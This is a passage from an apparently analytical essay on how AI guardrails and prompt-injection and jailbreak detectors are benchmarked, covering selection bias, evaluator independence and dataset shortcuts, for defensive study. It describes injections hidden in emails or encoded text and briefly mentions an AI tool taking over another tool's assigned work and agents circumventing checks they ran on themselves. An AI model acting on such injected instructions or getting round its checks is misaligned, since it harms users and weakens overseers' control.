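| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.65 |
| Block everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Block nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The last two rows follow from the formula. Judging by the paper's breakdown by type of harm, the two detection columns in its results table appear to be swapped, so the table here switches them back. This doesn't affect the scores.

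All six general models scored above all five products, though Mistral Large and NeMo were nearly tied, and NeMo is itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for harmful information, which suggests that it detected the jailbreak template rather than the harmful request. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post on the same results, reports that some products flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These false alarms don't lower a product's score, because the score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreaks.

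The comparison was somewhat unfair to the products. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks, not harmful questions in general. GPT-4 also did the initial labelling of the test requests, which may have increased its agreement with the labels, although people reviewed the borderline and harmful requests. The benchmark also didn't account for speed and cost, which matter to anyone who has to check every message.

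In a follow-up, *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, and their results reversed part of the finding. Qwen3Guard, the best specialized guardrail, caught 94.9% of harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak and blocked no harmless ones. The best general model caught 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and took almost four times as long. General models did better overall on jailbreaks, where Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also blocked 81.9% of the harmless ones. Two specialized tools were best at detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They caught 92.1% and 95.6%, against at most 69.2% for the general models, but Waibl and colleagues had prompted the general models to look for harm, not injections.

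The wording of the short prompt given to a general model can determine whether a guardrail outperforms it. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a general model caught between 11% and 93% of one kind of injection, depending on which of four prompts it received. It also blocked 18.9% of legitimate cases with the 93% prompt, compared with 1.4% with the 11% prompt. A builder can therefore make a guardrail look good just by choosing a poor prompt for the competing model.

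Machine-learning researchers have known about weak baselines for years. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) questioned the apparent advances in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), examined 12 reproducible neural-network methods from leading conferences. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could beat 11 of them. A researcher may spend months tuning a new method and only an afternoon tuning the old one, and the published comparison then partly measures the difference in effort.

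The same problem occurs with coding agents. Some researchers let a program revise an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and checks around the model), hoping that it learns from failures. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared the revised harnesses with the original on 34 tasks that had played no part in the revisions. Both solved 63.2% on average, although the revised harnesses had improved on the tasks used for the revisions.

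### What a single case can establish

Social scientists have long defended case studies against the charge that one case proves nothing. Robert Yin argues in the textbook *Case Study Research* that a case study is more like an experiment than a survey because it generalizes to a theory, which other cases can test, rather than to a population. Bent Flyvbjerg points out in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that one well-chosen case can refute a general claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

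A single case can refute the claim that a guardrail always works. If one hard reset slips past a command check, the check doesn't block every hard reset. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros, 2026) reports a case study, conducted under Yin's guidelines, in which three AI tools were assigned separate jobs and one took over work meant for another. That one project shows that assigning roles to tools does not guarantee that they will keep to them.

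A case can also reveal how something fails. In Weber and colleagues' study, edits to one exam showed up in another. They traced this serious defect, which several hundred automated tests had missed, to a hidden assumption about question numbers. Other developers can look for the same weakness without knowing how common it is. Weber and colleagues also use what Flyvbjerg calls a critical case. Their developer was both the user and the expert, so checking should have been as easy as possible. It still held up the work, so they expect it to be a bottleneck for most other teams too.

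A case study without a comparison can support guardrail claims such as "this check can stop this mistake", "this rule does not always work" and "here is how the agent got around it". It can't show that a tool halves the number of accidents, which requires a comparison, or establish a miss rate, which requires a count of the opportunities to catch a mistake. It can, however, suggest which comparison to make. Abdo and Brom suspect that their checks failed because the agent ran them on itself, and that ordinary software the agent can't overrule would work better. They have not tested this, but someone could run the same check both ways on the same tasks to find out.

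## When one party builds, tests and reports

A fair baseline helps much less when the builder does all five jobs of the test. Most of the resulting bias comes from ordinary decisions that any engineer makes while getting a tool to work.

### Picking the best of twenty

Builders usually test a guardrail more than once. They score a version on their test cases, change the wording, score it again, and release the version with the highest score. On average that score is too high, even if every version is equally good, because choosing the highest score favors versions that did well by chance.

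Suppose a builder writes 20 versions of a guardrail, each of which would catch 80% of all attacks, and tests each version on 50 attacks. By chance alone, the scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of 20 scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, or 10.6 points. This is an approximation, and the exact binomial calculation gives 9.9 points. The builder will therefore typically report a catch rate of about 90% for a guardrail that catches 80%.

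In practice the errors are not independent. All 20 versions face the same 50 attacks and share most of their design, so they tend to catch the same easy attacks and miss the same hard ones. If the 50 attacks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no version an advantage over the others. Only the luck that differs between versions inflates the winner's score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation for 20 versions with true catch rate $p$ on $n$ cases is roughly

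$$1.87\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.75 the winner looks about 5 points too good, and with 0.9 about 3 points.

A larger test set also helps. With 500 attacks and independent errors, the inflation falls to about 3 points. Scoring the winner on fresh attacks removes the inflation entirely, but only the first time those attacks are used. If the builder dislikes the new score, adjusts the guardrail and retests it on the same attacks, those attacks have become part of the tuning.

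The formula assumes the builder picks blindly among finished versions. Real builders read the cases the guardrail missed and write the next version to catch them. This can push the score towards 100% with little improvement on new attacks, and a reader who doesn't know how many rounds the builder went through can't correct for it.

### Labels, settings and scores

Testing a safety tool requires deciding what counts as harmful, and builders naturally use the policy they built into the tool. The prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, show how much policies differ. NVIDIA's prompt for one of its guardrails lists profanity as unsafe. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for an OpenAI guardrail leaves profanity out and treats everything it doesn't list as safe. Blocking a message only because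 it contains swear words is therefore correct under NVIDIA's policy and a false block under the other. When builders label the test cases, their guardrail scores higher because it follows their policy, and rivals that follow a different policy score lower.

Builders are also better at running their own tool. They know which settings suit it, and when it produces an odd result, they suspect a faulty setup and fix it. They may accept a similar result from a rival tool as a genuine failure.

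Many classifiers produce a score instead of a verdict, and the builder chooses the threshold above which the guardrail blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results is another round of tuning.

The choice of metric can flatter even a useless tool. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, one of the datasets in the Artificial Analysis comparison, are toxic, so a guardrail that never blocks anything is right 93% of the time. The F1 score avoids this by combining the catch rate with precision, the share of blocks that are correct:

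$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}$$

A guardrail that never blocks anything gets an F1 score of zero. But F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. A guardrail that blocks everything scores about 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, another dataset in the comparison, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

The builder also decides which results to publish. A guardrail that is as good as its rival will win about half of their comparisons by luck, and a builder who publishes only the wins will appear to have beaten the rival every time. Companies often keep internal evaluations private, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government analysis.

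### The dispute over researcher bias

Nobody has measured how much these choices matter across guardrails in general, but researchers have tried to in defect prediction, where programs estimate which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014), in *Researcher bias*, converted 600 results from 42 studies to a common score and looked for what explained the differences. The research group accounted for 31% of the variance, while the prediction method, which the studies were meant to compare, accounted for 1.3%.

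Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues replied in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* (2016) that the groups had worked with different materials. Of the 23 groups, 13 used only one family of datasets. Groups also tended to reuse the same metrics, which here are the measurements of code that the program uses to make its predictions. The association between research group and dataset was 0.56, and between research group and metric 0.65, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A group that always works with easy data will get good results whether or not it is honest and competent.

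The statistical method made this worse. It assigns any variance that factors share to the one entered first in the model, and Shepperd and colleagues had entered the research group first. Group and dataset each explain 31.0% of the variance alone but only 42.2% together, so whichever comes first gets 31.0% and the other gets 11.2%. About 20% of the variance could be attributed to either.

To separate the factors, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues analysed only the 126 results from one family of datasets, Eclipse. They put research group and metric in separate models because the two were closely linked. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.235 for metric and 0.127 for group. It was 0.122 for prediction method in the same model as group, so group mattered about as much as method on these data. They concluded that most of the apparent group effect came from researchers' tendency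 to reuse datasets and metrics.

Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the Eclipse results came from only 7 of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the NASA family of datasets, which had 351 results from 14 groups, all using the same type of metric. Their figures for the share of variance that each factor explains are:

| Factor | All data, factor alone | All data, joint model | Eclipse only | NASA only |
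|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| Dataset family | 31.0% | 11.2% | Same for all | Same for all |
| Metric | 12.4% | 5.2% | 17.8% | Same for all |
| Prediction method | 8.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Much of the 31% may reflect the choice of data, so it is not a sound estimate of bias. But the NASA results all share one dataset family and one type of metric, and among them the research group still explained about four times as much of the variation as the method did. Some of the group's share may come from differences among the NASA datasets, since groups could choose different ones.

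Neither side measured bias directly. Shepperd and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that the research group is probably a proxy for other factors, such as expertise and preferred ways of analysing data. Someone deciding whether to rely on a guardrail has reason for caution either way, because other people may fail to reproduce a result that depends on the tester's skill or hopes.

Both sides recommend testing on more varied data. Shepperd and colleagues also recommend blind analysis, in which the analyst doesn't know which method produced which results. They recommend joint studies as well, to avoid comparing an expert's use of one method with a novice's use of another.

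### Two outside tests, job by job

Outside testing removes some of these problems, depending on which of the five jobs the outsiders do. GuardBench, a benchmark by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Artificial Analysis comparison, which the firm made "in partnership with NVIDIA", divide the jobs differently:

| Job | GuardBench, as IBM Research describes it | Artificial Analysis comparison |
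|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Joint Research Centre | Artificial Analysis, from three open datasets |
| Labelling | Creators of the 40 datasets | Creators of the three datasets |
| Running the tools | Not stated | Artificial Analysis |
| Scoring | Not stated | Artificial Analysis |
| Reporting | Public leaderboard, then IBM's own article | Artificial Analysis, with NVIDIA as partner |

GuardBench combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, compared with 76% to 82% for the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten. IBM's researchers had already considered their models the most powerful available, and this outside test supported their view. It is also hard to attribute six places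 in the top ten to one version scoring well by chance.

The article is still IBM's account of its own models' success, and IBM would have had little reason to write it if they had come last. IBM doesn't name the metric behind the percentages or give a false-block rate, and an average over 40 datasets can hide poor results on a few of them. IBM trained the models only on English data and presents the result as evidence that they work in other languages, but it doesn't give separate scores for those languages. Most of the datasets were older than GuardBench, so developers may have used some of them for tuning.

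Artificial Analysis tested each guardrail on the same 7,232 prompts. It describes its analysis as independent and publishes the instructions it gave each model, so others can check the setup. But it doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed or whether NVIDIA influenced the choice of datasets and metrics, which matters because several of the guardrails tested were NVIDIA's.

Artificial Analysis ran each guardrail the way its builder recommends. NVIDIA's and Meta's guardrails therefore used their builders' own prompts or built-in templates. Some guardrails from IBM, Google and OpenAI need a policy from the customer, so the firm wrote one for each. This rule is reasonable, but it means some tools ran on instructions their builders had refined, while others ran on an outsider's first attempt. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma, for example, was broader than the four categories Google advertises,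 so a poor score might only show that the tool was tested outside those categories.

Another overlap involves the Allen Institute for AI, which created both WildGuardTest, one of the three datasets, and WildGuard, one of the guardrails in the comparison. The headline score weights the three datasets equally, so a third of WildGuard's score depends on its own builder's labels, even though an outside firm ran the test.

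### Who pays the evaluators and what they can see

Most of the 2026 debate about independence concerns evaluators of whole AI models, but the same incentives apply to anyone who tests a company's guardrails. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models. It classifies 68% of them as internal and finds that a few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, some with funding from the developers they help to evaluate.

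Funding can also come from a company's staff. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted. Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and it refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control. Publishing the figures lets readers judge the conflict of interest, but 38% of Transluce's revenue still came from people whose employers it might criticise.

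Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluators, allows companies to pay for evaluations but not to make the payment depend on the findings. It also bars companies from owning the evaluator or doing other significant business with it.

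These conditions leave some pressures on evaluators in place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's longer standard for omitting pending job offers and providing no remedy for an evaluator's fear of losing future access. An evaluator who takes no money may still soften a report to be invited back.

Evaluators can find only what a company lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging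 Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but evaluators clearly can't test a version they never receive.

Outside evaluators' access improved in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's in October, and METR will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

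Access may come with limits on what evaluators can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what gets published out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). Even if that concern is genuine, a company that can remove a finding from an outside report can create the same gap in the evidence as a builder who omits a bad result.

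Publishing a finding doesn't mean a company will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and counted 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly would count as unresponsive, so companies may have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings. Still, outsiders have no public evidence that companies fixed most of the problems.

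An independent test can also be a bad one, since an evaluator with no stake in the result will still get a poor answer from poor labels. In the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) describes doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly says that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure.

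### Outside audits as of December 2026

Outside audits of AI companies still depend largely on promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessment in some situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

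Some recent state laws also provide for outside assessment, and *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A mandate may achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The Accord's pledges also don't bind non-signatories, such as an individual programmer who publishes a rule file or a coded check.

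### What builders can see and outsiders can't

Builders have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test every version during development, while an outsider may see only one. They also know how the tool works and how to tell a real failure from a faulty setup. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, asks companies for their internal test results and for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. Without this help, an outside tester may underrate a good tool or miss a dangerous ability.

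The builder's greatest advantage is access to real traffic. A company that runs a guardrail in its own product can see what people ask for, how often attacks occur and which legitimate requests the guardrail blocks. Privacy and commercial secrecy usually prevent it from sharing these records. Outsiders have to use substitutes such as ToxicChat, a dataset published in 2023 whose prompts come from real users, but only those of one chatbot's public demo. To test a permission checker, outsiders also need to know what the user asked for.

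NTIA warns that pushing companies to open up to outside scrutiny may discourage them from examining themselves rigorously. For example, an engineer may look less hard for failures if every failure will appear in a public report. NTIA still concludes that self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough.

Splitting the work between the builder and outsiders keeps some of the builder's advantages. The builder can supply the settings and a sample of real traffic, while outsiders choose additional cases, label them without seeing the guardrail's decisions, and publish the score whatever it is. Companies already hand over parts of the work, as Anthropic did when it commissioned outside tests of auto mode. The outsiders still depend on the builder for an honest sample, because they aren't allowed to see the records they would need to check it.

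## When the test data resemble the training data

Outsiders who test guardrails mostly use public prompt collections, and builders train their guardrails on many of the same ones. A classifier can then score well by recognizing where a prompt came from, without having learned what makes a request harmful.

Suppose a builder's harmful prompts all come from a collection of jailbreaks, and the harmless ones all come from an archive of office email. The jailbreaks are mostly long role-playing stories, and the emails have greetings, dates and signatures. The builder shuffles the prompts, trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. A classifier that had learned only "allow whatever looks like an office email and block everything else" would get almost every test prompt right. In use, it would block a student's question about the French Revolution and allow an email with a hidden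 instruction to forward the user's passwords. The test prompts were not in the training data, but they came from the same two sources, so the test could not reveal the problem.

### Other shortcuts

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label only in a particular set of data. Examples include a prompt's source, its length, the position of a suspicious instruction, and words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests for reliance on such words by including harmless prompts whose wording it describes as adversarial-looking.

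Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset of 5,441 artificial prompts in which a classifier can't identify attacks by an instruction's position or by typical attack words alone. Harmful and harmless instructions both appear inside and outside a quoted document, and some harmless prompts contain typical attack words, as in a question about ignoring whitespace in a program. A classifier trained on these prompts still scored 100% when Akhi picked the test prompts at random, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When the test included three types of attack that the classifier had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% it would have scored by blocking every prompt.

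Akhi then added just 24 training examples of two of the missing types, one of which hides the attack in encoded text. The classifier's catch rate on encodings it had never seen rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded text that it allowed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Every encoded example in the training data was an attack, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat any encoded text as an attack. A builder who tested only on encoded attacks would have reported a large improvement without noticing the false alarms.

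### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A safety tool can't score well on a leave-one-dataset-out test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity ran such a test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He merged two of the datasets because they were so alike, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for 11 of the 17, knowing the source is enough to label every prompt correctly.

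Fomin trained a classifier on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set once. For dataset $D_i$ in the full collection $\mathcal{D}$, the result is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on everything except $D_i$, and the metric can be accuracy or any other score. Ordinary cross-validation instead shuffles all the prompts into, say, five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing.

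The classifiers were simple statistical models that used a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Fomin scored them by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. The other three models also did worse:

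| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the drop may come from the way Fomin computed the AUC, which pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. A score of 0.7 from one of them may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell. Six of the datasets have an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on them with and without training prompts from the same source, again using Llama-3.1-8B:

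| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is an archive of real office email, so every block counts as an error and accuracy is one minus the false-block rate. A classifier trained on other Enron emails blocked 0.8% of the test emails, while one trained without any Enron emails blocked 17.4%. The smallest gaps between the two accuracy columns may be due to chance, because the columns use different samples from each dataset and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts.

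The average gap also doesn't predict how a classifier will do on any particular new source. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use outside tools, out of the training data, the classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

### Why the scores fall and why seven remedies failed

To test whether the activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using a version that separates them into more interpretable features. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

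This shows that a classifier could use the source as a shortcut, but not that it did. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. There was also a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, where the source alone doesn't reveal whether a prompt is malicious. Such a dataset may have its own shortcuts, such as a few templates that its attacks share. It may also use a different definition of an attack from the other datasets, or contain a type of attack that they lack. A classifier that fails for lack of examples needs better training data, and removing shortcuts won't help.

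Fomin tried seven remedies. Three changed how much weight each dataset or type of attack had in training. Others balanced malicious and harmless prompts, penalized the classifier for retaining information about the source, or switched off suspected shortcuts. The best of the seven improved average accuracy on datasets left out of training by 0.7 points.

The remaining remedy, which deleted the parts of the activations that best identified the source, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting the same amount of information at random had almost no effect. The information that identifies the source therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would make it hard to remove the first without losing some of the second.

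Training on a single dataset may be riskier still. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested two jailbreak detectors on datasets other than the one they had been adapted to. Their average false-block rates were 47% and 33%.

Builders can run these tests on their own tools. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their detector, Gate, this way and found that it performed much worse than average on one left-out dataset with an unusual role-playing structure. Their headline results still come from ordinary cross-validation.

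A leave-one-dataset-out test is most useful when a builder claims that a classifier will work on prompts from new sources, but it is too easy if the datasets were all made in a similar way. Like any test with a fixed set of prompts, it also underestimates how well attackers do when they adapt to a particular defence.

### Public prompts and new ones

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the classifier, which outsiders usually can't do with a finished product, but they can write new prompts to test it. New prompts also guard against benchmark contamination, where test cases were already in the training data. Many guardrails are adapted from language models trained on vast amounts of web text, and Goehausen and Sousa think this text almost certainly included the popular prompt-injection datasets.

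Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The table shows four of the guardrails, along with two trivial rules whose scores follow from the number of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
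|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Allow everything | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Block everything | 61.5% | 93.1% |

Young suggests that the public scores may be misleading because of contamination. But the new set also has a much smaller share of harmless prompts, 10 of 145 compared with 500 of 1,300 in the public set. A guardrail that allows everything would therefore score almost 32 points lower on the new prompts without having memorized anything. Llama Guard 3-8B allowed 97% of the harmless prompts and caught only 22% of the harmful ones, so the different mix could explain most of its 26-point drop.

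The mix of prompts doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard's score fell. Young's totals imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. With 135 harmful new prompts, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The new prompts may simply have been harder. Young wrote them for the study, many in the language of business or research, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack expected to succeed. Some may not be harmful at all. One example in the paper is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). A guardrail is arguably right to allow this question. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could still have been applying a stricter policy than the one the guardrail follows.

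Isolating contamination would require new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. A much lower score on the new prompts would point to memorization. Young changed both style and novelty, and says the study cannot prove contamination. The study does show that a high score on well-known jailbreaks is poor evidence that a guardrail will catch harmful requests written in professional language.

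Young also concludes that Granite Guardian 3.2-5B generalized best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But this guardrail had little accuracy to lose, since it scored 56% on one set and 50% on the other, and a coin flip would average 50% on both. It also answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of its responses.

### GuardNet and a rival's score of zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector made by the security company Protect AI got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test of 50 prompts and 0.000 on another of 200. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence that the detector had memorized public data. They work at Quickium Technology, which is building GuardNet, a competing detector.

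The second test, JBB-Behaviors, consists of 100 plain requests for harmful content and 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which Protect AI's detector isn't meant to tell apart. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector looks for prompt injections in English and does not detect jailbreaks. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful, but it isn't an injection, so the detector should let it through. Fomin also found that the detector caught none of the plain harmful requests, although it caught every attempt to extract a password.

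Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the perfect score. Neves and colleagues had a language model write the 50 prompts for their private test set, so the detector had probably never seen those exact prompts. But the prompts may still have resembled attacks in its training data.

The score of zero is suspect for another reason. Neves and colleagues say they tried different blocking thresholds and reported each detector's highest F1 score. Half of the test prompts are harmful, so any detector can reach 0.667 with a threshold low enough to block everything, which means its highest score can't be zero.

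GuardNet's F1 score fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, not far above the 0.667 it would have scored by blocking every request. It blocked 53% of the harmless requests. Even 0.714 overstates its performance, because it uses the threshold that worked best on that same test. Neves and colleagues also report that two general language models beat GuardNet, scoring 0.828 and 0.807.

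Fairer tests of Protect AI's detector still found serious weaknesses. The company followed good practice by testing the detector on whole datasets held out of training, and reports that it caught 99.7% of attacks among 20,000 prompts. That result did not carry over to other people's data. In Akhi's test, the detector caught only 36.7% of 60 injections from a public dataset of human-written prompts, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 49%. Fomin found that it caught 8% of injections hidden in material such as emails.

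The detector did much better on Akhi's artificial prompts, with 93.6% accuracy. It caught all 300 attacks in encoded text, but that test contained no harmless encoded text. When Akhi tested it separately on 50 harmless encoded examples, it blocked 88% of them, so it may have learned the same shortcut as Akhi's own classifier.

A detector from the company deepset had the opposite problem. On test prompts from the same dataset as its training data, it caught 59 of 60 human-written injections and blocked no harmless prompts. On Akhi's artificial prompts, it caught every attack but also blocked 332 of 418 harmless prompts, or 79%.

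### Fourteen guardrails on four datasets

The choice of dataset matters for other guardrails too. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 of them on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. Overall catch rates ranged from 84% to 16%. The rates for individual datasets varied even more, as these five guardrails show:

| Guardrail | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | RealToxicityPrompts |
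|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 54.5% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron Safety | 99.0% | 100% | 88.3% | 73.0% |
| WildGuard | 100% | 100% | 93.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama Guard | 92.2% | 92.9% | 63.1% | 22.0% |
| EthicalEye | 6.8% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 71.5% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both consist of requests that a chatbot should refuse, yet Qwen Guard caught all of the requests in HarmBench and little more than half of those in StrongREJECT. EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, caught over three times as much as Llama Guard in RealToxicityPrompts, which contains naturally occurring text, some of it offensive. But EthicalEye caught almost nothing in HarmBench. A builder could make either EthicalEye or Llama Guard look far better than the other by choosing the dataset.

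The benchmark has a milder form of the flaw in the email archive example. All 35,938 harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts. The other three datasets contain only harmful samples, so a guardrail could score 100% on them by blocking everything. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results for RealToxicityPrompts alone, where harmful and harmless samples share a source. The top guardrails ranked in roughly the same order there.

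But the labels in RealToxicityPrompts are doubtful. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each prompt and of the text that followed it, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a sample harmful if the average of the two scores exceeded 0.5 for any type of toxicity. The guardrails received only the prompt, so allowing a harmless prompt could count as a miss if its continuation was highly toxic.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on a scoring decision. It can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Under that rule it had a catch rate of 84.0% but also blocked 46% of the harmless samples. If they had counted "controversial" as safe, Qwen Guard would have had a catch rate of 46.8% and ranked tenth.

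## One project and one model

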